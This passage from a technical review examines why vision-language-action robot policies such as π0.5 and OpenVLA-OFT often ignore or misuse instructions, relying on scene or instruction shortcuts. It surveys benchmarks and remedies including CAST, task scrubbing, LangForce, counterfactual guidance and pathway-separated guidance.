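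π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of trials it completed the original task, which nobody had asked for. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 78.6% of trials and completed the requested task in only 0.4%. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports much the same behavior: given new instructions in familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the new target and lifted the old one in 94.0% of trials.

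Lack of skill explains some of these failures. In more than half of the trials in which π0.5 touched the right object, it still didn't finish the task. But lack of skill alone doesn't explain why a robot would complete a different task. Fang and colleagues also removed the original target from the 15 scenes that test spatial instructions, without changing the new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing an object also leaves the robot with fewer wrong choices, but the new task still required the same movement, so the presence of the old target must have caused many of the failures.

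The shortcut can also affect the order and number of steps. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. The robot often started with the apple when they asked for the banana first, and it frequently also added the banana when they asked only for the apple.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 trials. Extra demonstrations helped, but less as the number of tasks grew. Training on one new task brought success on that task to 90%, while training on five new tasks and one original task brought average success on the new ones to only 28%.

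### Why more data may not be enough

The shortcut can persist even in a large dataset with many scenes and tasks, such as Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings from many laboratories that robot developers often use for training. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports little variety in the images within each laboratory's recordings and little overlap between laboratories. A camera angle or tabletop therefore identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on this pool all picked up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's recordings.

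To analyze this, Xing and colleagues use a simplified model with two laboratories that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Let $u$ be the task and $z$ an irrelevant feature such as the viewpoint, and suppose the two vary independently within each laboratory. The normalized mutual information between them is then

$$\bar I(u, z) = \frac{2\,I(u,z)}{H(u) + H(z)} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within the two laboratories. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is zero and the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly, so the measure equals 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each laboratory, $C$ is 8 bits and the measure falls to a third. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty, though. What has changed is that four tasks remain possible, so the sentence now has 2 bits to supply.

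More varied training data helps only if the variation doesn't reveal the task. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, on LIBERO demonstrations from two viewpoints, and then on a version with ten viewpoints, one for each task. The second dataset was more diverse, but each viewpoint identified its task, so the instruction added no information. When the researchers tested tasks from viewpoints that had been paired with other tasks, MiniVLA's success rate dropped to zero.

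Xing and colleagues also showed on a real arm that changing the data can remove the shortcut. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. π0 succeeded 20% of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 would mean it always did the task that went with the viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut score fell to zero and success rose to 75%, even though the training data still didn't contain the two swapped combinations.

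The new demonstrations also gave π0 more practice, but breaking the link between viewpoint and task explains at least much of the improvement. Xing and colleagues also tried generating each original image from the other viewpoint, which added no new tasks. This lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%.

### The same data can produce different policies

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used the viewpoint test to compare models. They took two LIBERO-Spatial tasks and filmed all demonstrations of one from one viewpoint and all demonstrations of the other from a different viewpoint. The viewpoint therefore always identified the task during training, so $H(l \mid v)$ was zero for every model. At test time, they swapped the viewpoints and recorded which bowl the gripper was closer to when it first closed. The shortcut rate is the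 share of swapped trials in which the robot went for the bowl that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

When the viewpoints were furthest apart, the shortcut rate was 99% for π0, 100% for both π0.5 and MiniVLA, and 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA. The information bound was the same for all four models, so it can't explain the difference. Although SmolVLA avoided going for the wrong bowl, it usually failed to complete the right task. It succeeded in only 10% of swapped trials, compared with 62% when the viewpoints matched those in training.

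Gerigk and colleagues then changed SmolVLA's backbone without changing the rest of the design. Of all the variants, the one with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones they tried, but the variant that used it also had a high shortcut rate and rarely succeeded. A VLM that is better at answering questions about pictures doesn't necessarily produce a policy that relies more on its instructions.

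To see how the viewpoint affected the action, researchers blocked the action part of the network from reading one kind of input at a time, layer by layer. They measured whether its internal representation moved closer to that of the instructed task or that of the task matching the viewpoint. In the models they examined, image information moved the representation toward the viewpoint's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, language information in later layers moved it back toward the instructed task. In models that relied on the viewpoint shortcut, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

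Even SmolVLA's resistance to the shortcut depended on how obvious the visual cue was. On a real two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired each task with a cup of a particular color, and SmolVLA never followed the color instead of the instruction. When the background also differed between the tasks, it followed the visual cues instead of the instruction in 27.5% of swapped trials.

How strongly a model relies on the scene instead of the instruction depends on the wording of the request as well as the proportions of tasks in the training data. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives, then tested it on a real arm. With that mix, the instruction adds an average of 0.53 bits of information about the task once the scene is known. In a scene with three soft drinks, most demonstrations were of picking up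 the Coke, but when asked for Sprite or Fanta, π0.5 went for the Coke in only one of 20 trials. In a scene with three identical cups, most demonstrations were of picking up the middle one, and when asked for the left or right cup, π0.5 took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. Pretraining may have taught the model brand names better than "left" and "right".

### Giving each picture several instructions

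If the scene shortcut causes these failures, weakening it should reduce them, especially in scenes that allow more than one task. Trying a remedy for the shortcut therefore also tests this explanation.

The most direct remedy is to change the data. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) generates new instructions and movements for existing recordings. At points where the robot could have done something else, a VLM proposes another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command, such as "turn right". A separate policy that has learned only these simple commands then generates the movement, so the same image appears in the training data with several instructions and a different movement for each.

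Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound. If $c$ is the simple command, then

$$I(l; a \mid v) \;\ge\; H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid l, v)$$

The right-hand side grows when the same image is paired with many robot commands and each instruction implies only one of them. If left and right turns are equally common at a junction and the instruction always determines the turn, the instruction provides at least 1 bit of information about the command.

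In tests on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in three real environments, the method roughly doubled the success rate, reported as a 27% improvement. On a robot arm, the new data doubled the success rate when there were distracting objects in the scene and made little difference when there weren't. This strongly supports the explanation, because without distractors the robot can infer the task from the picture and has little need for the instruction. The success rates improved even though human judges rated only about 70% of the new instructions as accurate.

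### Making the picture a less reliable guide

Task scrubbing, the method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, leaves the recordings alone and changes the training. They add a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features before those features meet the language. The classifier learns as usual, but its gradient reaches the visual part of the network with the sign reversed, so the visual part learns to make the classifier fail. The combined loss is

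$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $w$ sets the strength of this pressure.

In the viewpoint test, scrubbing lowered π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in swapped trials from 0% to 48%. Its success with the original viewpoints hardly changed. SmolVLA's success in swapped trials rose from 10% to 73%, although it hadn't been taking the shortcut before scrubbing. The results for π0.5 were less reliable. One of three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success with the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%.

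After training with scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the method doesn't erase that information. Gerigk and colleagues think it works because the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction an easier signal to rely on.

By the paper's measure, simply penalizing attention to the image made language responsible for over 90% of the influence on the action part's representation. Yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials, so even a large measured influence of language on the representation doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction.

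The tests of scrubbing so far have used only pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the method could become harder to apply, because a scene often provides legitimate information about the task. For example, a robot can open a drawer only if there is one in the scene, so a visual system that hides whether there is a drawer would be a poor basis for control.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

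Lian and colleagues built their method, LangForce, around the ratio between a policy that uses language and one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, l)}{p(a \mid v)} = \log p(l \mid a, v) - \log p(l \mid v)$$

The right-hand side is large when someone who saw both the picture and the movement could guess the instruction much better than someone who saw only the picture. It is zero if the picture alone reveals the instruction. Increasing it should therefore favor movements that depend on the instruction.

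The action expert reads 64 special tokens, called latent action queries, instead of everything in the backbone. Training runs the backbone twice, once with the queries before the instruction, so they can draw on only the image, and once with the queries after it, so they can draw on both. The model learns to predict actions in both passes, and the training objective has an extra term based on how well the model predicts the instruction in the vision-only pass. At run time, the model uses only the queries placed after the instruction.

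Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 57.5% with the queries alone and to 66.5% with the full method. On a real arm that had to pick up a named vegetable, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8% across 120 trials. The derivation doesn't fully explain these gains. In the vision-only pass, the queries contain only information already in the image, so they can't show what an action adds to a guess about the instruction. The extra term may help for another reason, such as by training the backbone to predict language.

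Xu and colleagues tested LangForce independently on LIBERO-PRO, another variant of LIBERO. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 21% of trials on average and π0.5 in less than 1%. When the instruction stayed the same and objects swapped places, LangForce succeeded in about 7% and π0.5 in about 21%. The models differ in their backbones and training, so the objective may not explain the whole pattern. But Xu and colleagues suspect that tying actions more tightly to language made the policy neglect visual cues. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the corresponding failure, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement that no longer suits the scene.

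### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues, works on a finished policy without changing its weights. The system computes two action chunks for the same image, $a_{\text{cond}}$ with the instruction and $a_{\text{uncond}}$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

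With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the gripper would move 2 cm right, toward the old target, without an instruction, and 1 cm right with one. At $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, it moves only 0.5 cm right. At $\omega = 3$, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 1 cm left. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, changing $\omega$ has no effect. If $\omega$ is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

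The simplest version generates the second chunk without the instruction. On LIBERO-CF, it raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. A version with a separately trained vision-only policy raised that share to 46.3%. Since π0.5's own weights hadn't changed, the instruction must already have been influencing its actions, but too weakly to override the influence of the scene. OpenVLA-OFT's actions depended less on the instruction, so there was less influence to amplify, and its success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

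The guidance did more to stop the model from doing the old task than to help it complete the requested one. With the separately trained policy, π0.5 completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%, but its success on the requested task rose by only 8.5 points, to 21.7%. Other obstacles besides the scene shortcut evidently still keep the model from completing the requested task.

Fang and colleagues also tried randomly leaving out instructions during training, a standard way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. With π0.5, this lowered success on the spatial tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the robot completed the old task in 86.5% of trials. Leaving out instructions trains a policy to act on the scene alone, as it does when it takes the shortcut.

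Amplifying the whole instruction also has a drawback. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two ways the words affect the action. They can help the model find the target in the image, or they can directly trigger a movement to a place where the arm went during training. Guidance that compares actions with and without the whole sentence changes both effects, so it can strengthen the tendency to return to the old place as well as the search for the right object.

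## Why does a robot that does listen still reach for the wrong place?

Suppose someone moves the butter to the far side of the table and asks the robot for it. The arm goes to the spot where the butter stood in every demonstration. The word "butter" may have sent it there, so the robot hasn't necessarily ignored the request. This is the instruction shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement or a reach to a familiar place, whatever the present scene requires.

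This failure needs a different remedy from the scene shortcut, though the two can look the same to an onlooker because both take the arm to a familiar place.

### LIBERO-PRO and an error in its code

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue especially bluntly in *LIBERO-PRO* that VLAs ignore language. They changed the appearance and position of objects in LIBERO tasks, the wording of the instructions, and what the instructions asked for. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed almost every trial, and π0.5 succeeded in 8% to 38% of trials, depending on the suite. When the instruction asked for something new, no model averaged more than about 2% success on any suite.

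In one task that Zhou and colleagues examined, the robot put the salad dressing in the basket when told to, but it did the same when the instruction read "xxx". When a can of alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. They reported nearly identical trajectories whether they replaced, moved or removed the target or garbled the instruction, and they concluded that the models replay memorized movements.

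The "xxx" test is weak evidence for that, because the salad dressing task belongs to the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen and colleagues describe a worse problem with the scores for new requests. The released code wrote each new request into the task file but read the request from the file's name, which still contained the old one. The policy therefore received the old request while the success condition checked the new one, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the error. The same error also kept the paraphrases from reaching the policy and may have affected the garbled instructions.

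Chen and colleagues corrected the code and ran π0.5 again, with 500 trials for each entry in this table (success in percent).

| Suite | Unchanged | Paraphrase | Objects swapped | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

π0.5 does respond to new requests, then, but it still fails most of them. The tasks themselves are feasible. A scripted program that read the target's name from the instruction and knew where everything stood completed 90 of 100 trials with new requests on Object, where π0.5 managed 11%.

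Xu and colleagues' comparison of LangForce with π0.5 may need the same correction. In it, π0.5 scored below 1% on new requests and LangForce scored 21%, but the corrected scores for π0.5 average about 26%.

### Finding the object or looking up a movement

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealized policies. A grounded policy works out what the words refer to, $r(l)$, finds it in the present scene with some procedure $g$, and acts on the result:

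$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid v, l) = \pi\big(a \mid g(v, r(l))\big)$$

A lookup finds the demonstrated instruction most similar to the new one and performs the movement that went with it:

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid v, l) = \pi\big(a \mid k(l)\big), \qquad k(l) = \arg\min_j \, d\big(f(l), f(l_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a vector, $d$ measures the distance between two vectors, and $l_j$ is the $j$-th demonstrated instruction.

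A lookup would do well on nuisance changes. "Grab the butter" is closer to "pick up the butter" than to any other demonstrated instruction, and a new tablecloth makes no difference to a policy that doesn't use the scene to choose its movement. But a lookup fails when the butter moves, and also when a request has no demonstrated counterpart, because it must pick a movement from some other task.

Both policies can fit the same demonstrations because each instruction in LIBERO goes with a narrow range of movements. Even the standard test scenes barely differ from the recorded ones. For 90% of the test scenes, Chen and colleagues found a demonstration of the same task in which the objects were, on average, within 0.3 cm of their test positions in LIBERO-Object and within 1.7 cm in LIBERO-Long. If the butter is always in the same place, a policy that looks for it and a policy that has memorized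 its position will make the same movement.

The training objective can't tell the two apart either. With flow matching, the best possible prediction is the average direction from noise to demonstration, given the inputs:

$$u^*(A^\tau, \tau, v, l) = \mathbb{E}\big[A - \varepsilon \mid A^\tau, \tau, v, l\big]$$

If $k(l)$ nearly determines the demonstrated chunk $A$, replacing $v$ and $l$ with $k(l)$ hardly changes this average. A policy that only looks up an action chunk from $k(l)$ therefore reaches almost the same loss as a grounded policy.

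This reverses the argument about the scene shortcut, where the picture left little uncertainty about the instruction. Here, the instruction leaves little uncertainty about the movement, so the most the scene can contribute, $I(v; a \mid l) = H(a \mid l) - H(a \mid v, l)$, is small.

No real VLA is a pure lookup. The formula leaves out the cameras, but a working robot uses them to adjust its grasp. More realistically, the instruction may select a familiar movement, which vision then fine-tunes.

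### Familiar behavior in failed trials

Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with a changed scene or instruction. Because success rates don't show what a robot did when it failed, an annotator compared each recording with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the demonstrations.

π0.5 carried out the original task in 52% of the trials, a different demonstrated task in 15%, and a combination of pieces from several tasks in 1%. Together these familiar behaviors made up 69% of the trials. The robot did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved with no recognizable aim in only 4%. Excluding trials where the change was mild enough that the familiar behavior could still be correct, the familiar share was 87% of 291 trials. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly, with familiar behavior in 73% of trials and aimless movement in 13%. A second annotator labeled 117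 of the π0.5 trials and agreed with the first on whether the behavior was familiar in 91% of them.

Either shortcut could explain the trials in which the robot repeated the original task, since the scene often suggested that task too. The switches to another task are better evidence for the instruction shortcut, especially on Goal. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 performed another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the changed words must have caused these switches. But when the researchers changed only the destination on Spatial, the robot followed its original placement movement in all 30 trials.

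Tests on the Object suite show that π0.5 also keeps using its cameras. When the target moved by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When the target and another object swapped places, the robot mostly went to the target's old place. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues put a different object in the target's old place and then shifted it by 10 cm. All nine times, the robot adjusted smoothly to the new position and picked up the wrong object. This rules out the replay of fixed coordinates that Zhou and colleagues' account suggests, at least for π0.5.

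### Telling the two shortcuts apart

Swapping two objects can't show which shortcut a robot took. If the butter and the milk trade places and the arm goes to the butter's old position, the robot may be relying on the scene or on the word "butter". *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, by Zhang and colleagues, separates the two by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object in it. It uses five cases from LIBERO-Object in which the requested object is away from its training position, where it stood in the demonstrations of its own task. The arm could then go to the position of the scene's usual target, the requested object's training position, or the requested object's actual position.

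Researchers tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. TurboVLA is a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Training place of the requested object | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
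| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The π models nearly always changed course when the request changed, but they almost never reached the requested object. The claim that models ignore language is therefore wrong for them, though it fits the first three models here.

These results seem to conflict with the viewpoint tests of Gerigk and colleagues, in which π0 and π0.5 followed the scene and SmolVLA didn't. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Gerigk and colleagues deliberately tied each of two tasks to its own viewpoint, whereas Zhang and colleagues used released models trained on many more tasks. The shortcut a model takes therefore depends on both the model and its data, so architectures shouldn't be sorted into those that follow instructions and those that don't.

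The kind of request probably matters too. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed the scene's original task instead of the requested one in most trials, but many of the requests named objects that the robot never had to pick up in training. It had not learned to associate those names with a place to reach, so it may have chosen its action from the scene instead.

### Replacing what the action expert reads

If the instruction selects a familiar behavior, that selection should be detectable inside the network. In π0.5, the action expert receives the images and the instruction as vectors, called keys and values, that the backbone computes for every image patch and word. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal trials in which the robot had carried out the wrong demonstrated task. Keeping the image fixed, they computed these vectors for the instruction the robot had received and for each of the ten demonstrated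 instructions. In 34 trials, the vectors for the received instruction were closest to those for the task the robot had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

So the internal state contains information about the coming mistake that isn't in the wording alone. But this is a correlation, so the action expert might not use that information.

Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the state while the robot was moving. They ran 50 pairs of Object tasks four times each. In each trial, the scene and instruction came from one task, but the software always gave the action expert backbone vectors computed from the other task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 control trials that kept their own vectors. The robot completed the original task in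 every control trial but never with the replaced vectors. The same experiment on GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 trials.

These results show that the replaced state influences where the arm goes, but not that the instruction caused the change, because the replacement also contained a picture of another scene. That picture never changed, so the robot was effectively acting on an outdated image, which may be why it never completed the other task either. The effect also varied between pairs. π0.5 changed course all four times in 25 of them and never did in 21.

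A smaller test by Chen and colleagues better isolates the effect of the instruction. They kept the image fixed, swapped in the vectors for a different instruction and generated a single action chunk. The chunk shifted more toward the movement demonstrated for that instruction than toward the movements for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18 (1 would mean the same direction). However, a single chunk can't show where the arm would have ended up.

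### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

A robot that reaches for the butter's old place may be unable to find the butter, or it may find it and still reach for the old place. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the words for an object attend to the image patches that show it after it has moved. They divided this by the attention to the average patch, so a value of 1 means no preference.

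For π0.5, the value was 6.4. It fell to 1.3 on the same patches when the instruction named a different object, so the high value depended on the name, not just on how conspicuous the object was. The values for the other four models tested were between 0.8 and 1.5. In π0.5, attention from the name follows the moved object even though the arm usually doesn't. π0.5 had this ability before it was trained on LIBERO, but the original π0 did not.

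Attention shows where a network can take information from, but not how it uses that information, so Zhang and colleagues blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. On the first route, image patches take in information from the instruction, and the action expert then reads the patches. This is the route that can carry the butter's current location. On the second, the action expert reads the words directly. They blocked a route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged.

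Zhang and colleagues tried this on five Object tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. In two of them, the requested object now stood where the robot had been trained to reach for a different task, so the robot could have reached it out of habit. The researchers didn't count those reaches as correct, but they kept all 200 trials in the total.

π0.5 normally reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and cut closures at the training place from 119 to 61. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of trials in which π0.5 completed the full task from 15 to 81 across all five tasks. π0.5 was therefore already using its ability to find the named object, but the direct route often overrode it.

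In familiar scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in most trials with either route blocked. It succeeded in 249 of 250 trials without the direct route and 213 of 250 without the route through the image. Both routes lead to the same place when the object is in its usual position, so training does little to favor one over the other.

Blocking the direct route could improve behavior for some incidental reason, so Zhang and colleagues tested what information that route carried. In a task that asked for orange juice, they gave the image patches the normal instruction but let the action expert read the instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper closed where that second object had been during training. It never did so with the normal instruction or with the direct route blocked. The direct route was therefore carrying the location associated with the instruction in training.

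They also tried blocking only the object's name. Blocking it on the route through the image removed every correct reach, but blocking it on the direct route barely helped (30 reaches instead of 29). Either the direct effect depends on more of the sentence than the name, or the other words already contain information about the object by the time the action expert reads them.

The same intervention also shows how little attention maps reveal about where the robot will reach. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object more than twice as often, yet the action expert's attention to that object barely changed.

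The interventions show only that these routes made a difference in these trials, which used simulated tasks and one arm. The routes also aren't fully separate. In π0.5, information from the image can enter the word tokens before the action expert uses them, and image patches that have taken in information from the instruction might also send the arm to an old place. In π0, blocking either route didn't produce reliable reaches to the moved object, which suggests that π0 had no grounding for the shortcut to override. The same wrong reach can therefore have different causes in two closely related models.

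### One instruction, several correct movements

If a lookup persists through training because each instruction goes with only one kind of movement, the remedy is to show the same instruction with several. Chen and colleagues do this with equivariant counterfactual training, which keeps the instruction the same while changing the scene and the correct movement. Its counterpart, CAST, pairs one image with several instructions.

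In LIBERO they made the new demonstrations from the old ones. The software mirrors the objects on the table, mirrors the path of the gripper to match, replays the path in simulation and keeps the run if the robot completes the task. Training then puts each original demonstration in the same update as its altered partner and adds their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(v, l, a) + L(v', l, a')\big]$$

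where $v'$ and $a'$ are the altered scene and movement. A lookup would have to output the same thing in both scenes, so it can no longer fit the data.

With swapped objects, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 36% to 59%. Both versions trained for the same length of time with the language part of the backbone frozen. Most of the gain came from the new data. Putting partners in the same update added another 2 to 5 points on three suites and nothing on Object. In each altered layout, the objects and furniture were on average at least 6.4 cm from their positions in any test layout of the same task, so the altered layouts weren't close copies of the test layouts.

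More of the original data didn't have this effect. When Chen and colleagues used all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success with swapped objects hardly changed on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on the Object suite. More trial-and-error practice in the original scenes didn't help either.

The improvement was larger on a real arm. Every version of the policy learned from 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One version trained on demonstrations from a single layout, and the others trained on 100 from each of four layouts. With the objects and the box in new positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The four-layout policy succeeded in 30, or 35 when training also paired the demonstrations. In the original layout, success dropped only from 40 to 37 of 40 trials.

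We would expect practice in four layouts to help in a fifth even if the theory were wrong. But the number of demonstrations wasn't what limited performance, since a policy trained on only 100 demonstrations from the single layout did about as badly as the one trained on 400.

The extra training helps only with distinctions that the new data contain. Before it, π0.5 put the bowl in its old destination in 29 of 30 Spatial trials that asked for a new one. Afterwards it did so in 3. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names the same black bowl, so the policy doesn't have to use the object's name. As a result, success on new requests rose from 21% to 28%, a smaller gain than with swapped objects.

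In their first attempt on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back, and success in the original scenes dropped from 94% to 24%. They attribute the drop to the main landmarks staying in similar parts of the image, so that the policy could hardly distinguish the mirrored scene from the original but had to learn a different movement for each. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects after the front-to-back mirroring, moved the landmarks to different parts of the image and brought success back above 90%.

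This fits well with the theory that the instruction alone must not determine the movement, but the instruction and the picture together must. Making the scenes easy to tell apart prevented the damage but did not produce grounding by itself, since even the versions that recovered succeeded in less than 8% of trials with swapped objects. These were also small preliminary runs on one suite.

### Adjusting the two routes separately

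Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no new training. Their method, pathway-separated guidance, uses the blocked routes to estimate how much each contributes, then strengthens one and removes the other. At each flow-matching step, the model predicts a direction $u$ for the action chunk. The software computes it again with each route blocked and takes the differences:

$$u_{\text{image}} = u - u_{\text{image route blocked}}, \qquad u_{\text{direct}} = u - u_{\text{direct route blocked}}$$

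It then uses

$$\tilde u = u + 5\,u_{\text{image}} - u_{\text{direct}}$$

in place of $u$ for the movement of the arm, and leaves the opening and closing of the gripper alone. For $u_{\text{image}}$, the block covers only the main camera's patches and the nouns in the instruction.

In this example, positive values of one number in the chunk mean right and negative values mean left. The butter used to be on the right and is now on the left. The model predicts 0.4 with both routes, 0.6 without the route through the image, and −0.1 without the direct route. The route through the image therefore contributes $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the direct route contributes $0.4 - (-0.1) = 0.5$. The guided prediction is then $0.4 - 1.0 - 0.5 = -1.1$, which is to the left, toward the butter.

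Fang and colleagues' guidance, by contrast, amplifies both effects together. If the prediction without any instruction were 0.1, their method with $\omega = 1.5$ would give $0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$, even further toward the old place. Something similar happened with the alphabet soup, where their guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 of 50 trials to 5. Most of the other reaches ended on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place.

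On the Object suite with swapped objects, pathway-separated guidance raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the standard suites fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each prediction took about 50% longer. Some of the trials were also used to choose the weights 5 and 1, but success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, on Object trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with them.

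The method can only amplify grounding that the model already has. It didn't increase the number of reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw the model's attention to the right object, and it almost never helped π0. With new requests in unchanged scenes, π0.5 improved only from 29.6% to 34.3%.

Distance was another obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal by more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached 24% of them without guidance and 50% with it. Replacing the model's estimate with a push toward the object's true position raised this to 81%, but the robot still completed only 18% of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures happened after the arm had reached the right object.

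## What does learning to move do to a model's knowledge of words and images?

π0 and π0.5 both start from the same VLM, PaliGemma. Yet in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, only π0.5 could match an object's name to the right part of the image after the object had moved. Since the two models share a starting point, the difference must come from their later training.

That training changes the backbone because language, vision and control share its weights. Let $\theta_b$ be the backbone's weights, $h$ the internal representations that the action expert reads, and $L$ the error in the predicted movement. By the chain rule,

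$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_b}$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial h$ depends on how the action expert uses $h$. A new action expert has random weights, so at first it uses $h$ arbitrarily, and training adjusts the backbone's weights to fit that use. These changes can disrupt the language and vision abilities that depend on the same weights.

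Training on robot data can damage a model's knowledge of words and images even without a new action expert. OpenVLA has none, but its training data contain only short commands paired with movements. The objective does not reward answering questions about a picture, so training can alter the weights behind that ability without increasing the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### Lost, unused or overridden

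*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting directly by giving VLAs the picture-question tests that developers use for VLMs. OpenVLA scored zero on both TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, and the English version of MMBench, a more general test. Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was built on, scored 42.5 and 66.2 respectively.

These zeros probably overstate the loss. OpenVLA still scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of MMBench, compared with 55.7 for Prismatic, and a score that high would be strange if OpenVLA no longer recognized what was in the pictures. After so much training on action tokens, it may often fail to answer in the expected form.

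Knowledge can also survive training without guiding the robot. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, for a visible object other than the original target in LIBERO-Object scenes. The robot still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in at most 13.0%. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the policy's internal representations, could accurately identify the requested object.

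The probe result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction names the object and the classifier could succeed using the name alone. The change in the representations is more informative. They clustered by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards, as we would expect if the policy had learned to choose its task from the scene.

In other cases the knowledge does affect the movement, but something else overrides it. In π0.5, the direct route from the instruction to the action expert often did this. Protecting the backbone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the backbone had kept the ability.

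### Knowledge insulation

Physical Intelligence, the company that makes the π models, developed a three-part training method called knowledge insulation to protect the backbone (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*).

The backbone learns about movement by predicting action tokens. A tokenizer called FAST represents each motor's path over a chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. It then rounds the wave sizes and merges common sequences of numbers into single tokens. Predicting these tokens is similar to the backbone's original training, in which it predicted the next word.

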